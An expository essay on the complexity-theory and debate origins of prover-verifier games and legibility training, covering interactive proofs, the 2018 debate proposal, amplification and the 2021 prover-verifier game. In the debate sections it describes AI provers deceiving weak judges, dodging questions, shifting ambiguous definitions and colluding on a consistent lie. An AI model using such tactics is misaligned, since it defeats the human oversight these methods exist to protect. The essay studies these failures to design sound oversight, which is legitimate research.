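# Complexity-Theory Roots of Prover-Verifier Games and Legibility Training

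## Checkable answers and interactive proofs

Checkability training teaches an AI model to give answers that a weaker system can check. The prover, which is more capable but less trusted, produces an answer and an argument for it. The verifier, which is weaker but trusted, accepts or rejects the answer. Training improves the two in turn, with the aim that the verifier accepts the prover's correct answers and rejects its incorrect ones. The method is called legibility training when a person will ultimately do the checking. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks in these roles and called the setup a prover-verifier game. Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models in 2024.

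The idea of training a model to give answers that a weaker system can check has two plausible sources. One is computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve, which has studied weak verifiers and untrustworthy provers since 1985. The other is debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. Anil and colleagues write that notions of proof from complexity theory inspired their game. That doesn't settle the question, because debate also borrowed from complexity theory, so the idea could have reached them directly or through debate. Tracing these influences takes some knowledge of the theory, particularly what its theorems guarantee and under which conditions.

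### Answers with short proofs

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are questions with a yes or no answer for every input. A standard one is satisfiability. The input is a logical formula, for instance

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z),

and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Here the choice of x true, y false and z true does it. Three variables leave only eight choices to try. With n variables there are 2ⁿ, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on the hardest formulas. Checking is far easier: anyone who receives a satisfying assignment can plug it in and confirm it in a single pass through the formula.

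NP is the class of decision problems in which every input whose answer is yes has a short proof that a machine can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time stay below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. A bound of this kind is called polynomial, whereas 2ⁿ, which doubles with every added symbol, is exponential. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) described NP in terms of two machines. A prover with exponential time finds the proof and writes it down, and a verifier with polynomial time reads it. The prover's running time doesn't matter, because the definition limits only the verifier's.

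The definition also covers only one of the two answers. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, there is no obvious short proof to show a sceptic. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) illustrates this difficulty with a fable. King Arthur asks Merlin, who is infinitely clever but whom nobody trusts, to seat the knights at the Round Table so that no one sits beside an enemy. Merlin sees at once that no such seating exists. If one did, he could show it to the king, who would check it place by place. Instead, all he can show is a list of every possible arrangement, which the king could not get through in the lifetime of the universe.

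### Coins and questions

In 1985, two papers at the same conference, one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and the other by Babai, independently loosened the definition. Both let the verifier toss coins and ask the prover questions, instead of only reading a finished text. Goldwasser and colleagues compared the older kind of proof to one "written down in a book" and the new kind to one "explained in class". A lecturer has to answer only the questions that come up, whereas a writer has to answer in advance every question a reader might raise.

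Interaction helps a verifier only if it asks questions the prover cannot predict, so the verifier must toss coins. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (first version 1986) that a verifier that never tosses a coin can check only statements in NP. The prover can work out all of that verifier's questions beforehand and write down the entire exchange, which then serves as an ordinary short proof.

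A verifier that relies on coin flips gives up certainty. Babai and Moran (1988), in the full account of Babai's version of interactive proofs, illustrate this with a randomised test of whether a 300-digit number is prime. If the number is not prime, each run has a better than even chance of finding evidence of that, so the probability that it passes a thousand independent runs is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. They consider this more reliable than the published classification of finite simple groups, a proof of over 5,000 pages that very likely contains an oversight. They add that the verifier must flip the coins itself, because a prover that supplied them could choose the outcomes that suited it.

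The two 1985 versions of interactive proofs differ in whether the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. In Babai's version, the prover (Merlin) sees every toss the verifier (Arthur) makes, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff allow the verifier to keep its tosses secret. The difference reflects their purposes. Babai wanted the smallest extension of NP that would include certain problems about groups of matrices. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted the widest reasonable notion of an efficient proof so that they could measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of its conclusion. A year later, Goldwasser and Sipser showed that the two versions can handle the same class of problems.

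### Completeness and soundness

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the modern definition compactly. A prover p and a verifier v form an interactive proof for a decision problem when, for every input x,

- **completeness:** if the correct answer is yes, v accepts after its exchange with p with probability at least 1 − ε_c;
- **soundness:** if the correct answer is no, v rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover p′ takes the place of p.

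The two error probabilities ε_c and ε_s must add up to less than 1. Otherwise, a verifier that ignored the prover and tossed a coin would qualify, with an error of one half on each side. As long as the sum is below 1, the exact values hardly matter. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) allows an error of one third on each side. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of their paper, notes that a verifier can repeat the exchange many times and take a majority vote to push the error below 2⁻ⁿ on an input of length n.

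Completeness has to hold for only one cooperative prover, while soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power built solely to deceive this verifier. The verifier therefore doesn't need to know anything about the prover and, as Goldwasser and colleagues put it, has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. Soundness makes interactive proofs attractive to anyone who worries about powerful AI systems, but it is the harder condition to achieve by training, because a training run includes only some of the possible provers.

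Goldreich and colleagues report that any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the verifier can always be convinced of a true claim, but that a system in which the verifier never accepts a false claim can handle only problems in NP. Going beyond NP therefore requires allowing some small chance that the verifier is fooled. They also distinguish interactive proofs from a weaker notion, called arguments in cryptography. An argument is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, whereas in an interactive proof even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot fool the verifier beyond the permitted error. Since no neural network has unlimited computing power, the weaker guarantee might be enough for a trained verifier, but the theorems below concern the stronger one.

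### Proving that two graphs differ

The best-known example of an interactive proof, from Goldreich and colleagues, proves that two graphs are not isomorphic. It is also among the simplest examples, and Babai and Moran call it the most convincing. A graph is a set of points together with lines that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover who knows the relabelling can easily prove that two graphs are isomorphic by presenting it. Proving that they are not isomorphic seems to require ruling out every relabelling, and 20 points already allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Sometimes there is a shortcut, for instance when one graph has more lines than the other, but nobody knows of a kind of short written proof that works for every pair.

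A verifier can check a prover's claim that two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are not isomorphic by flipping coins and asking the prover questions. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks G₀ or G₁ accordingly.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the number of the graph from which H came.
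4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin. If they disagree, it rejects the claim.

Suppose first that the claim is true. Then H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, and a prover with enough computing power can find out which. It answers correctly every time, so the completeness error is zero.

Now suppose that the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic after all. A random shuffle of G₀ then has precisely the same probability distribution as a random shuffle of G₁. Whatever H the prover receives, the chance that the coin chose G₁ is still one half, so H carries no information about the coin, and no amount of computing power can extract information that is not there. Any answer is right with probability 1/2. Each new round uses a fresh coin, so a cheating prover survives m rounds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Twenty rounds bring that to 1 in 1,048,576, or about one in a million,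 and forty rounds to about one in a trillion. (In the original protocol the verifier sends all m shuffled graphs in one message, and the prover answers them all in another.)

Someone who claims to taste the difference between two wines could back up the claim in the same way, by repeatedly naming which wine had been poured out of sight. The verifier tests an ability that the prover can have only if the claim is true. It only has to shuffle labels and compare bits, and it never learns why the graphs differ. It also can't use the transcript to convince anyone else, because two accomplices could have made up the list of shuffled graphs and correct guesses together. Babai and Moran mention this difficulty with third parties as a general drawback of proofs in which the verifier tosses the coins.

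The coin must stay secret here too, because a prover that saw it would pass every round. Goldwasser and Sipser's equivalence implies that a public-coin protocol exists for the same problem, and Babai and Moran construct one, but it is more complicated.

### How far a verifier can reach

Interactive proofs turned out to be far more powerful than theorists had expected. For some years, the main evidence that they went beyond NP was graph non-isomorphism and a few problems about groups. Lund and colleagues recall that theorists generally believed they did not go far beyond it.

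PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a machine can reuse its memory, a PSPACE computation may run for exponential time. Lyuu (2007) presents the standard example as a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. The first player wants the formula to come out true, the second wants it false, and the problem is to decide whether the first player has a winning strategy. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a question of this form. If the first player set all the variables, the question would be satisfiability, and a winning assignment would be a short proof. With an opponent, a strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do. In a game with 100 variables, the opponent has 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of moves, so writing out the full strategy for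 a verifier is impractical.

In late 1989, researchers announced three results on interactive proofs by e-mail within a month. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, Nisan announced a result for several provers on 27 November; Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced one for a single prover on 13 December; and Shamir announced the full theorem on 26 December. Babai suspected that more than a dozen people had been racing for the last step. Shamir (1992) published the theorem in *IP = PSPACE*, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. It means that a polynomial-time verifier that can flip coins and ask questions can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, and to no others.

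Half of this was already known, since nothing outside PSPACE can have an interactive proof. The new half, that everything in PSPACE has one, rests on the technique of Lund and colleagues. Roughly, the verifier turns the prover's claim into a claim about polynomials, then asks questions that reduce it to a smaller claim of the same kind in each round. A prover that lied at the start must, with overwhelming probability, keep lying until the claim is small enough for the verifier to check alone. The December result is already enough to free Merlin in Babai's fable, because it lets him convince Arthur that no peaceful seating exists, with a chance of error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

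Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, interpret IP = PSPACE in terms of games. PSPACE is exactly the class of problems that a contest between two skilled players can decide. The theorem means that a verifier asking random questions can replace one of those players without any loss of power, though the 2018 debate proposal keeps both.

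The theorem's protocol needs more rounds as the input grows, and the prover may need far more computing power than any real machine has. The theorem can also fail when both parties consult an oracle, a source of answers that they can query but not inspect. This matters when human judgment is part of the proof.

Adding a second prover lets the verifier check even more problems. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that a machine can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, too long for a polynomial-time verifier to read in full. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers in 1988, on the condition that the provers cannot talk to each other or overhear the verifier's conversations with the others. Babai and colleagues later proved that the class of problems such systems can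 verify, called MIP, is exactly NEXP. Two provers are enough for every problem in the class, so adding more does not enlarge it.

A single prover can adapt each answer to what the verifier has asked so far. With two provers that cannot communicate, the verifier can check for this by putting all its questions to the first, then putting one of them, chosen at random, to the second. If the first has been adapting its answers, the two may disagree. The chance of this may be as small as 1 in N when there are N questions, but N·n repetitions bring the probability of going undetected below e⁻ⁿ. In effect, the provers have to answer from a huge, fixed table of answers, of which the verifier reads only a few entries. Both provers argue for the same verdict, so the verifier relies on their separation rather than on the opposition between provers that protects it in debate.

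MIP = NEXP also has one advantage over its predecessor, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems no machine can solve in polynomial time. Almost everyone believes the same is true of PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

### When both sides learn

Completeness and soundness describe a verifier with a fixed, analysed program. During training, however, the prover and verifier networks keep adjusting to each other, so the relevant point is where neither would gain from adjusting further. Game theory has two standard notions of this equilibrium, and Anil and colleagues use both, as do Hammond and Adam-Day.

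A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A game can have several equilibria. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, plays its best reply. If L₁ is the leader's loss and w₂*(w₁) is the follower's best reply to the leader's strategy w₁, the leader anticipates that reply and picks the w₁ that minimises L₁(w₁, w₂*(w₁)). In a Nash equilibrium, each player instead minimises its loss while taking the other's strategy as fixed. When the verifier leads, the order of play matches the definition of soundness, where the verifier's rule comes first and the prover can then be anything.

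## Two competing provers: the 2018 debate proposal and its sources

The verifier in an interactive proof protects itself by asking questions the prover cannot predict. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second prover instead, as capable as the first, that wins by exposing the first one's errors. The three, then at OpenAI, wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Human ratings are a poor training signal for such tasks because a rater who can't see the flaw in an answer will reward it.

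### The debate game

The simplest version has two debaters and a human judge.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither profits from helping its opponent.

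The last rule makes the game zero-sum. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and improves from the results, as AlphaZero did in Go and chess. After training, the model can skip the debate and stop after giving its answer in step 2. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and using it to judge most of the training debates.

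"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can think of nothing else that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debaters don't list everything there is to say about the two places. If Alice gave up on Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she would lose.

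The complete case for an answer is a tree, with a branch for every possible objection and reply. A debate follows a single path through that tree, so it is short enough for a person to read. The path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters made the best available move at every point. Similarly, we can learn something about an opening move in Go from a single game between strong players, but very little from a game between beginners.

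The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, that self-play will find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures. They consider whether the claim is true to be an empirical question, and the answer may vary by setting.

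Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Equal ability is fairly easy to arrange when a model debates a copy of itself, but truthfulness is harder. The 2018 rules don't force either debater to lie, since both may defend the same answer, and honesty is supposed to result from training. Whether it does depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and therefore on the judge.

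### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

Irving and colleagues study how far debate could reach in principle by replacing the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. On its own, H can handle only the problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. If one debater may show H evidence x, H can handle the problems in NP. Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, where people supply the right answers, and NP to reinforcement learning with a single model, where people only have to recognise a good answer. A second debater adds a challenge y, so the answer is yes when there is an x such that H accepts for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

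A formula with two variables is enough to show how such a debate works:

there is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y).

Alice claims that this statement is true, and Bob claims that it is false. Alice picks a value for x, Bob sees it and picks a value for y, and the judge plugs both in. If Alice makes x false, Bob wins with either choice, because y false makes the first bracket false and y true makes the second one false. If she makes x true, both brackets are true whatever Bob picks, so she can always win and the statement is true.

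If the formula is instead (x or y) and (not x or not y), Bob wins by copying Alice's choice, because the second bracket fails when both variables are true and the first fails when both are false. The statement is therefore false, even though some assignments, such as x true and y false, satisfy the formula. A single prover that set both variables could show the judge that assignment, but the judge would not learn from it whether Alice can win against every y.

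The same game settles every problem in PSPACE, because each can be translated in polynomial time into a statement of this form. Alice has a winning strategy if the statement is true, and Bob has one if it is false. The judge evaluates the formula only once, at the end, however many variables there are. With 100 variables, for example, the judge reads just one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates.

Irving and colleagues' theorem proves only that, in two sentences. To conclude that debate decides *exactly* PSPACE, one also needs to know that it can decide nothing outside PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the reason in a footnote to *Writeup*, a February 2020 progress report on debate. A machine can determine the winner by backtracking. It plays one debate to the end, records the verdict, goes back one move, tries the next alternative, and so on through the tree. This may take exponential time,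 but the machine only ever needs to store the current debate and its place in the tree. Polynomial memory is enough for this, because a polynomial-time judge can read only a polynomially long debate. Together with the theorem, this gives DEBATE = PSPACE.

Counting primes, another example from the 2018 paper, shows what Bob contributes. Alice states how many primes there are below 1,024 and how many of them are below 512, which gives the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong half. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks a wrong quarter, and after ten rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

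Without Bob, a judge who chose halves at random would rarely catch Alice's error. Alice could hide it in one half each time, so the judge would have to guess right ten times in a row, which happens with probability 1/1,024. The protocol of Lund and colleagues does not need Bob because it turns the count into a claim about polynomials, where a false claim disagrees with the truth at almost every point the verifier might pick.

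*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states the guarantee as completeness and soundness. If the right answer is yes, the honest prover A must convince the verifier with high probability, whatever prover takes B's place. If the right answer is no, the honest prover B must prevent any prover in A's place from doing so. Soundness is therefore weaker here than in an interactive proof, where the verifier catches a lying prover using its own random coin flips, because debate relies on an honest and sufficiently skilled opponent to catch the lie. The theorem gives no guarantee if the opponent misses the flaw or colludes.

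Irving and colleagues contrast debate, which reaches PSPACE, with direct judging, which reaches only NP. This contrast is correct for a judge that reads an argument and gives a verdict. But by Shamir's theorem, a judge that tosses coins can also reach PSPACE with a single prover. Adding a second prover makes the judge's task simpler, because it requires neither coins nor polynomials. Chen and colleagues also note that the debate theorem, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the parties consult an oracle such as human judgment.

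### What the theorem leaves out

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and they don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They take from the theorem the idea that a weak judge need not limit what a model can learn. They then devote a long section to ways debate could fail, most of which come from replacing H with a person or the ideal debaters with trained models.

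The theorem's judge, H, never makes a mistake, whereas people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge believes. Bob gets only one line of reply, and it may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The theorem suggests that debate works well above some standard of judging, but it doesn't establish whether people meet that standard. Irving and colleagues propose taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better ones, or training people to judge.

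Another difficulty is that the judge may not understand the subject of the debate. In one of Irving and colleagues' thought experiments, the debaters argue about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice names the lemma that contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows until a single inference is in dispute. The judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what half the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and they leave open whether a real person could do it reliably. Some good arguments may not narrow in this way, because their conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence together. The procedure works perfectly for such arguments only when a simple operation such as addition combines the evidence.

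Training raises further problems. The theorem covers only optimal play, which no real system achieves. Self-play could also go round in circles. Both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then one could start lying and win for a while. "AI safety via debate" ends its list with an item headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" It rejects the obvious remedy of rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the debaters could then agree on a consistent lie. The worry about training AI to be convincing applies to any method that rewards a model for convincing a judge, including methods with a single prover.

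### Four or six pixels

The 2018 paper reports results for only one experiment, which uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge is a neural network that sees only a few pixels of an image. Irving and colleagues first trained it to name the digit from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (those in the pen strokes), then kept it fixed. Two players see the full image. The honest player argues for the correct digit, and the other argues for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones.

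In the main version, each player commits to a digit before the first pixel is revealed, and the judge decides which of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better. To let the liar choose any wrong digit, the experimenters play the game once for each of the nine, and the honest player has to win every time. In a harder version, the liar does not commit to a digit and wins if the judge names any wrong one. The results below are averaged over who moves first.

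| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar not committed | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Moving second was an advantage. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players can reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevents the honest player from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

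This experiment hardly tests the theorem. The theorem assumes that debates grow with the size of the problem and that the judge never errs, but here the game ends after six moves and the judge is often wrong. Each statement is a single pixel, so players can't refute each other's earlier statements. The players also don't learn. They choose each move by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment can't show whether self-play leads to honesty.

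The experiment does show that the judge is more accurate with pixels chosen by two opponents than with random ones. When the liar does not have to commit to a digit, the judge picks from all ten digits, just as it does with random pixels, and its accuracy is 11.5 percentage points higher with four pixels and 15 points higher with six. The much larger gains in the last column come partly from making the liar commit. Irving and colleagues report no games in which a single honest player chooses all the pixels, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain comes from having an opponent and how much from having someone pick informative pixels.

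Irving, Christiano and Amodei kept the judge fixed because, they argue, training it together with the players would be a particularly bad test of debate. Such training requires knowing the truth, which debate is meant to do without. Checkability training trains the verifier together with the prover, so the two methods differ in more than the number of provers.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue in ordinary language about which it is, and may each reveal one pixel to the judge. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal play, but they left a proper experiment to others.

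### Competing provers before 2018

Complexity theorists had studied opposed provers for decades before the 2018 debate proposal. In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described alternation, a model of computation in which some steps succeed if at least one choice leads to acceptance, and others succeed only if every choice does. Alternating machines that run in polynomial time decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. If one player makes the first kind of choice and an opponent makes the second, this result is the same as the 2018 proposal's theorem about debate.

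In a refereed game, two provers with opposed goals exchange messages with a verifier that tosses coins. Much of what is known about these games comes from Feige and Kilian, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. They showed that such games with polynomially many turns can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Their proof uses the polynomial technique of Lund and colleagues. EXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

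Refereed games have this extra power because the verifier can hide information from the provers. According to the *Class Description* of refereed games in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, they decide only PSPACE when the verifier's coin flips are public. Goldwasser and Sipser had shown that hiding the coin flips makes no difference to the class of problems decided with a single prover, but it apparently does with two competing provers. In the 2018 debate game, everyone sees every statement, so debate is limited to PSPACE.

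The closest forerunner of the 2018 proposal is *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Approximation Algorithms for PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1993). In it, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues generalised proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Their verifier instead spot-checks a debate between two players, one arguing for yes and the other for no. They proved that it can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE even if it reads only a fixed number of bits of the debate and tosses a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge in DEBATE = PSPACE, by contrast, may read the whole transcript.

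Drucker, who later found shorter debates with the same property, explains in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that Condon and colleagues used the original result to show that for some natural PSPACE problems, finding even an approximate answer is as hard as finding an exact one. Nobody was going to hold these debates, but the journal version, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), opens with two candidates debating before a busy voter, a picture quite close to the one Irving and colleagues drew 23 years later.

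Irving and colleagues cite none of this work, nor anything else on interactive proofs. The only item on complexity theory in their reference list is Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, which supplies the theorem about quantified formulas. They may still have known of the earlier research, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, named Feige and Kilian as predecessors in 2023. But the 2018 argument requires nothing beyond the textbook. It took two ideas from complexity theory, describing PSPACE as a game between two players and measuring a form of supervision by the class of problems it can decide.

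The rest of the proposal was new. It replaced the polynomial-time judge with an actual person. The provers became models that would have to learn their strategies through self-play, whereas the older theorems assume that the best strategies are available. The purpose changed from classifying problems to alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and preferences.

### Amplification

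Debate also has a source within AI safety research. Irving, Christiano and Amodei write that they found it "while trying to better understand amplification", a training method that Christiano had been developing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method later that year. It starts with a person who can't answer a difficult question but can break it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. If all goes well, repeating this many times yields a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

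Amplification corresponds to a recursion of polynomial depth, which, like debate, can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In both methods, people deal only with small pieces of a tree that is too large to inspect.

Amplification and debate differ in where the subquestions come from and who answers them. In amplification, the person or a model imitating the person comes up with the subquestions, and independent copies of the model answer them. In debate, an opponent looks for the weak point, and the debater under attack has to defend itself. Debate can therefore work even when humans can't find the right subquestion. It can also be shorter. If the judge can compare two holiday destinations, a debate of two statements finds the best one, whereas amplification needs a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

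Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 connections. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the person. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions this way.

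### New rules in 2020

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles. They used short but confusing physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

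Free-form debates did not work as the theory predicts, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The honest debater was supposed to home in on the flaw in the other's argument, but the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or took control of the conversation by answering with a new question.

The team therefore introduced a stricter format. In each round, both debaters simultaneously present an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then raise objections to the other's argument. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a depth limit. The judge decides only the final round, which should concern a very narrow claim, and whoever wins that round wins the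 debate. To keep the test demanding, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

This exposed a further trick, the use of ambiguous words. In one of the report's examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the range includes 5, the claim about two primes is true, but 5 has been counted twice, once in each half. If it excludes 5, the halves don't overlap, but the claim is false. Until the meaning is fixed, the dishonest debater can switch to whichever reading avoids the current objection.

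Cross-examination prevents this evasion. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate and quote the reply to the judge. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't tailor its answer to the latest objection. In the primes example, the honest debater asks for a definition of "between" in mathematical symbols, and the copy replies "greater than 5 and at most 10". Under that definition, the claim of two primes is plainly false. If the reply had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the way the halves add up. If different copies give different replies, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

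Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the same class Babai and colleagues had found for two provers who cannot communicate. In both settings, isolation keeps a prover from adapting its answers, but in debate an opponent chooses the questions, so the judge doesn't have to. The argument assumes that the honest debater knows how the dishonest one would answer every question, because it is a copy of the dishonest one.

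People can't be copied, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one, each debater has a partner who waits outside the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the relevant point and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and tries to tell which answer came from Bob's partner. If Alice's partner guesses correctly, Alice's team wins. The researchers had not yet tested this version.

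Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but Barnes and colleagues were not sure it would suit machine learning. It rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others, and they suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium. They also left open what should happen when a dishonest argument is so long that neither debater can find its flaw. This difficulty later became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

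## One prover and a learned verifier: the 2021 game

The prover-verifier game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 goes back to a single prover, with no opponent to point out its errors. The prover sends one message, and the verifier asks no questions but has to learn which messages to accept. This protocol, one message followed by a verdict, is the one that defines NP. The analysis of which player should move first comes from game theory, and the training method from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks that learn by competing.

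### Two loss functions

Each problem instance consists of an input x and its right answer y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover sees x and sends a message z. The verifier sees z, along with as much of x as its design allows, and outputs a probability p_v(1 | x, z) that the answer is yes. Each network learns by lowering its own average loss over many instances:

verifier: L_v = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)]

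prover: L_p = E[−log p_v(1 | x, z)]

The verifier's loss is low when it assigns a high probability to the right answer. The prover's loss is low when the verifier assigns a high probability to "yes", whatever the right answer is. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61.

The prover always argues that the answer is yes. When yes is correct, the prover and verifier have identical losses, so the prover gains by helping the verifier, but when the correct answer is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier. The same network therefore plays both the cooperative prover in the definition of completeness and the hostile prover in the definition of soundness. Unlike in debate, which is always zero-sum, the players are in conflict only when the claim is false.

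Anil and colleagues restate completeness and soundness as recall and precision, which machine learning uses to evaluate classifiers. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. The game should allow some prover to achieve perfect recall, and precision should stay perfect whatever the prover does. A verifier that rejected everything would never accept a false claim, but it would fail on recall because no prover could get it to accept a true one.

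This standard allows no errors, which limits the game to problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day list the game under that class in their comparison of protocols. Anil and colleagues suggest that the prover could get closer to an interactive proof with a single message by sending the weights of a network that answers the verifier's questions. They leave this and all other back-and-forth to future work.

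### Eight orders of play

Each player in this game chooses a strategy by fixing its network's weights. The outcome depends on which player does so first and on when the problem instance appears. The prover's move, the verifier's move and the instance's appearance can occur in six different orders. The players can also move simultaneously, before or after the instance appears, which makes eight games in all.

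Anil and colleagues ask whether each game's equilibria are the same as its complete and sound protocols. Training will move away from a complete and sound protocol that is not an equilibrium, and it may get stuck at an equilibrium that is not complete and sound.

| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
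| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players at once, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, both players at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

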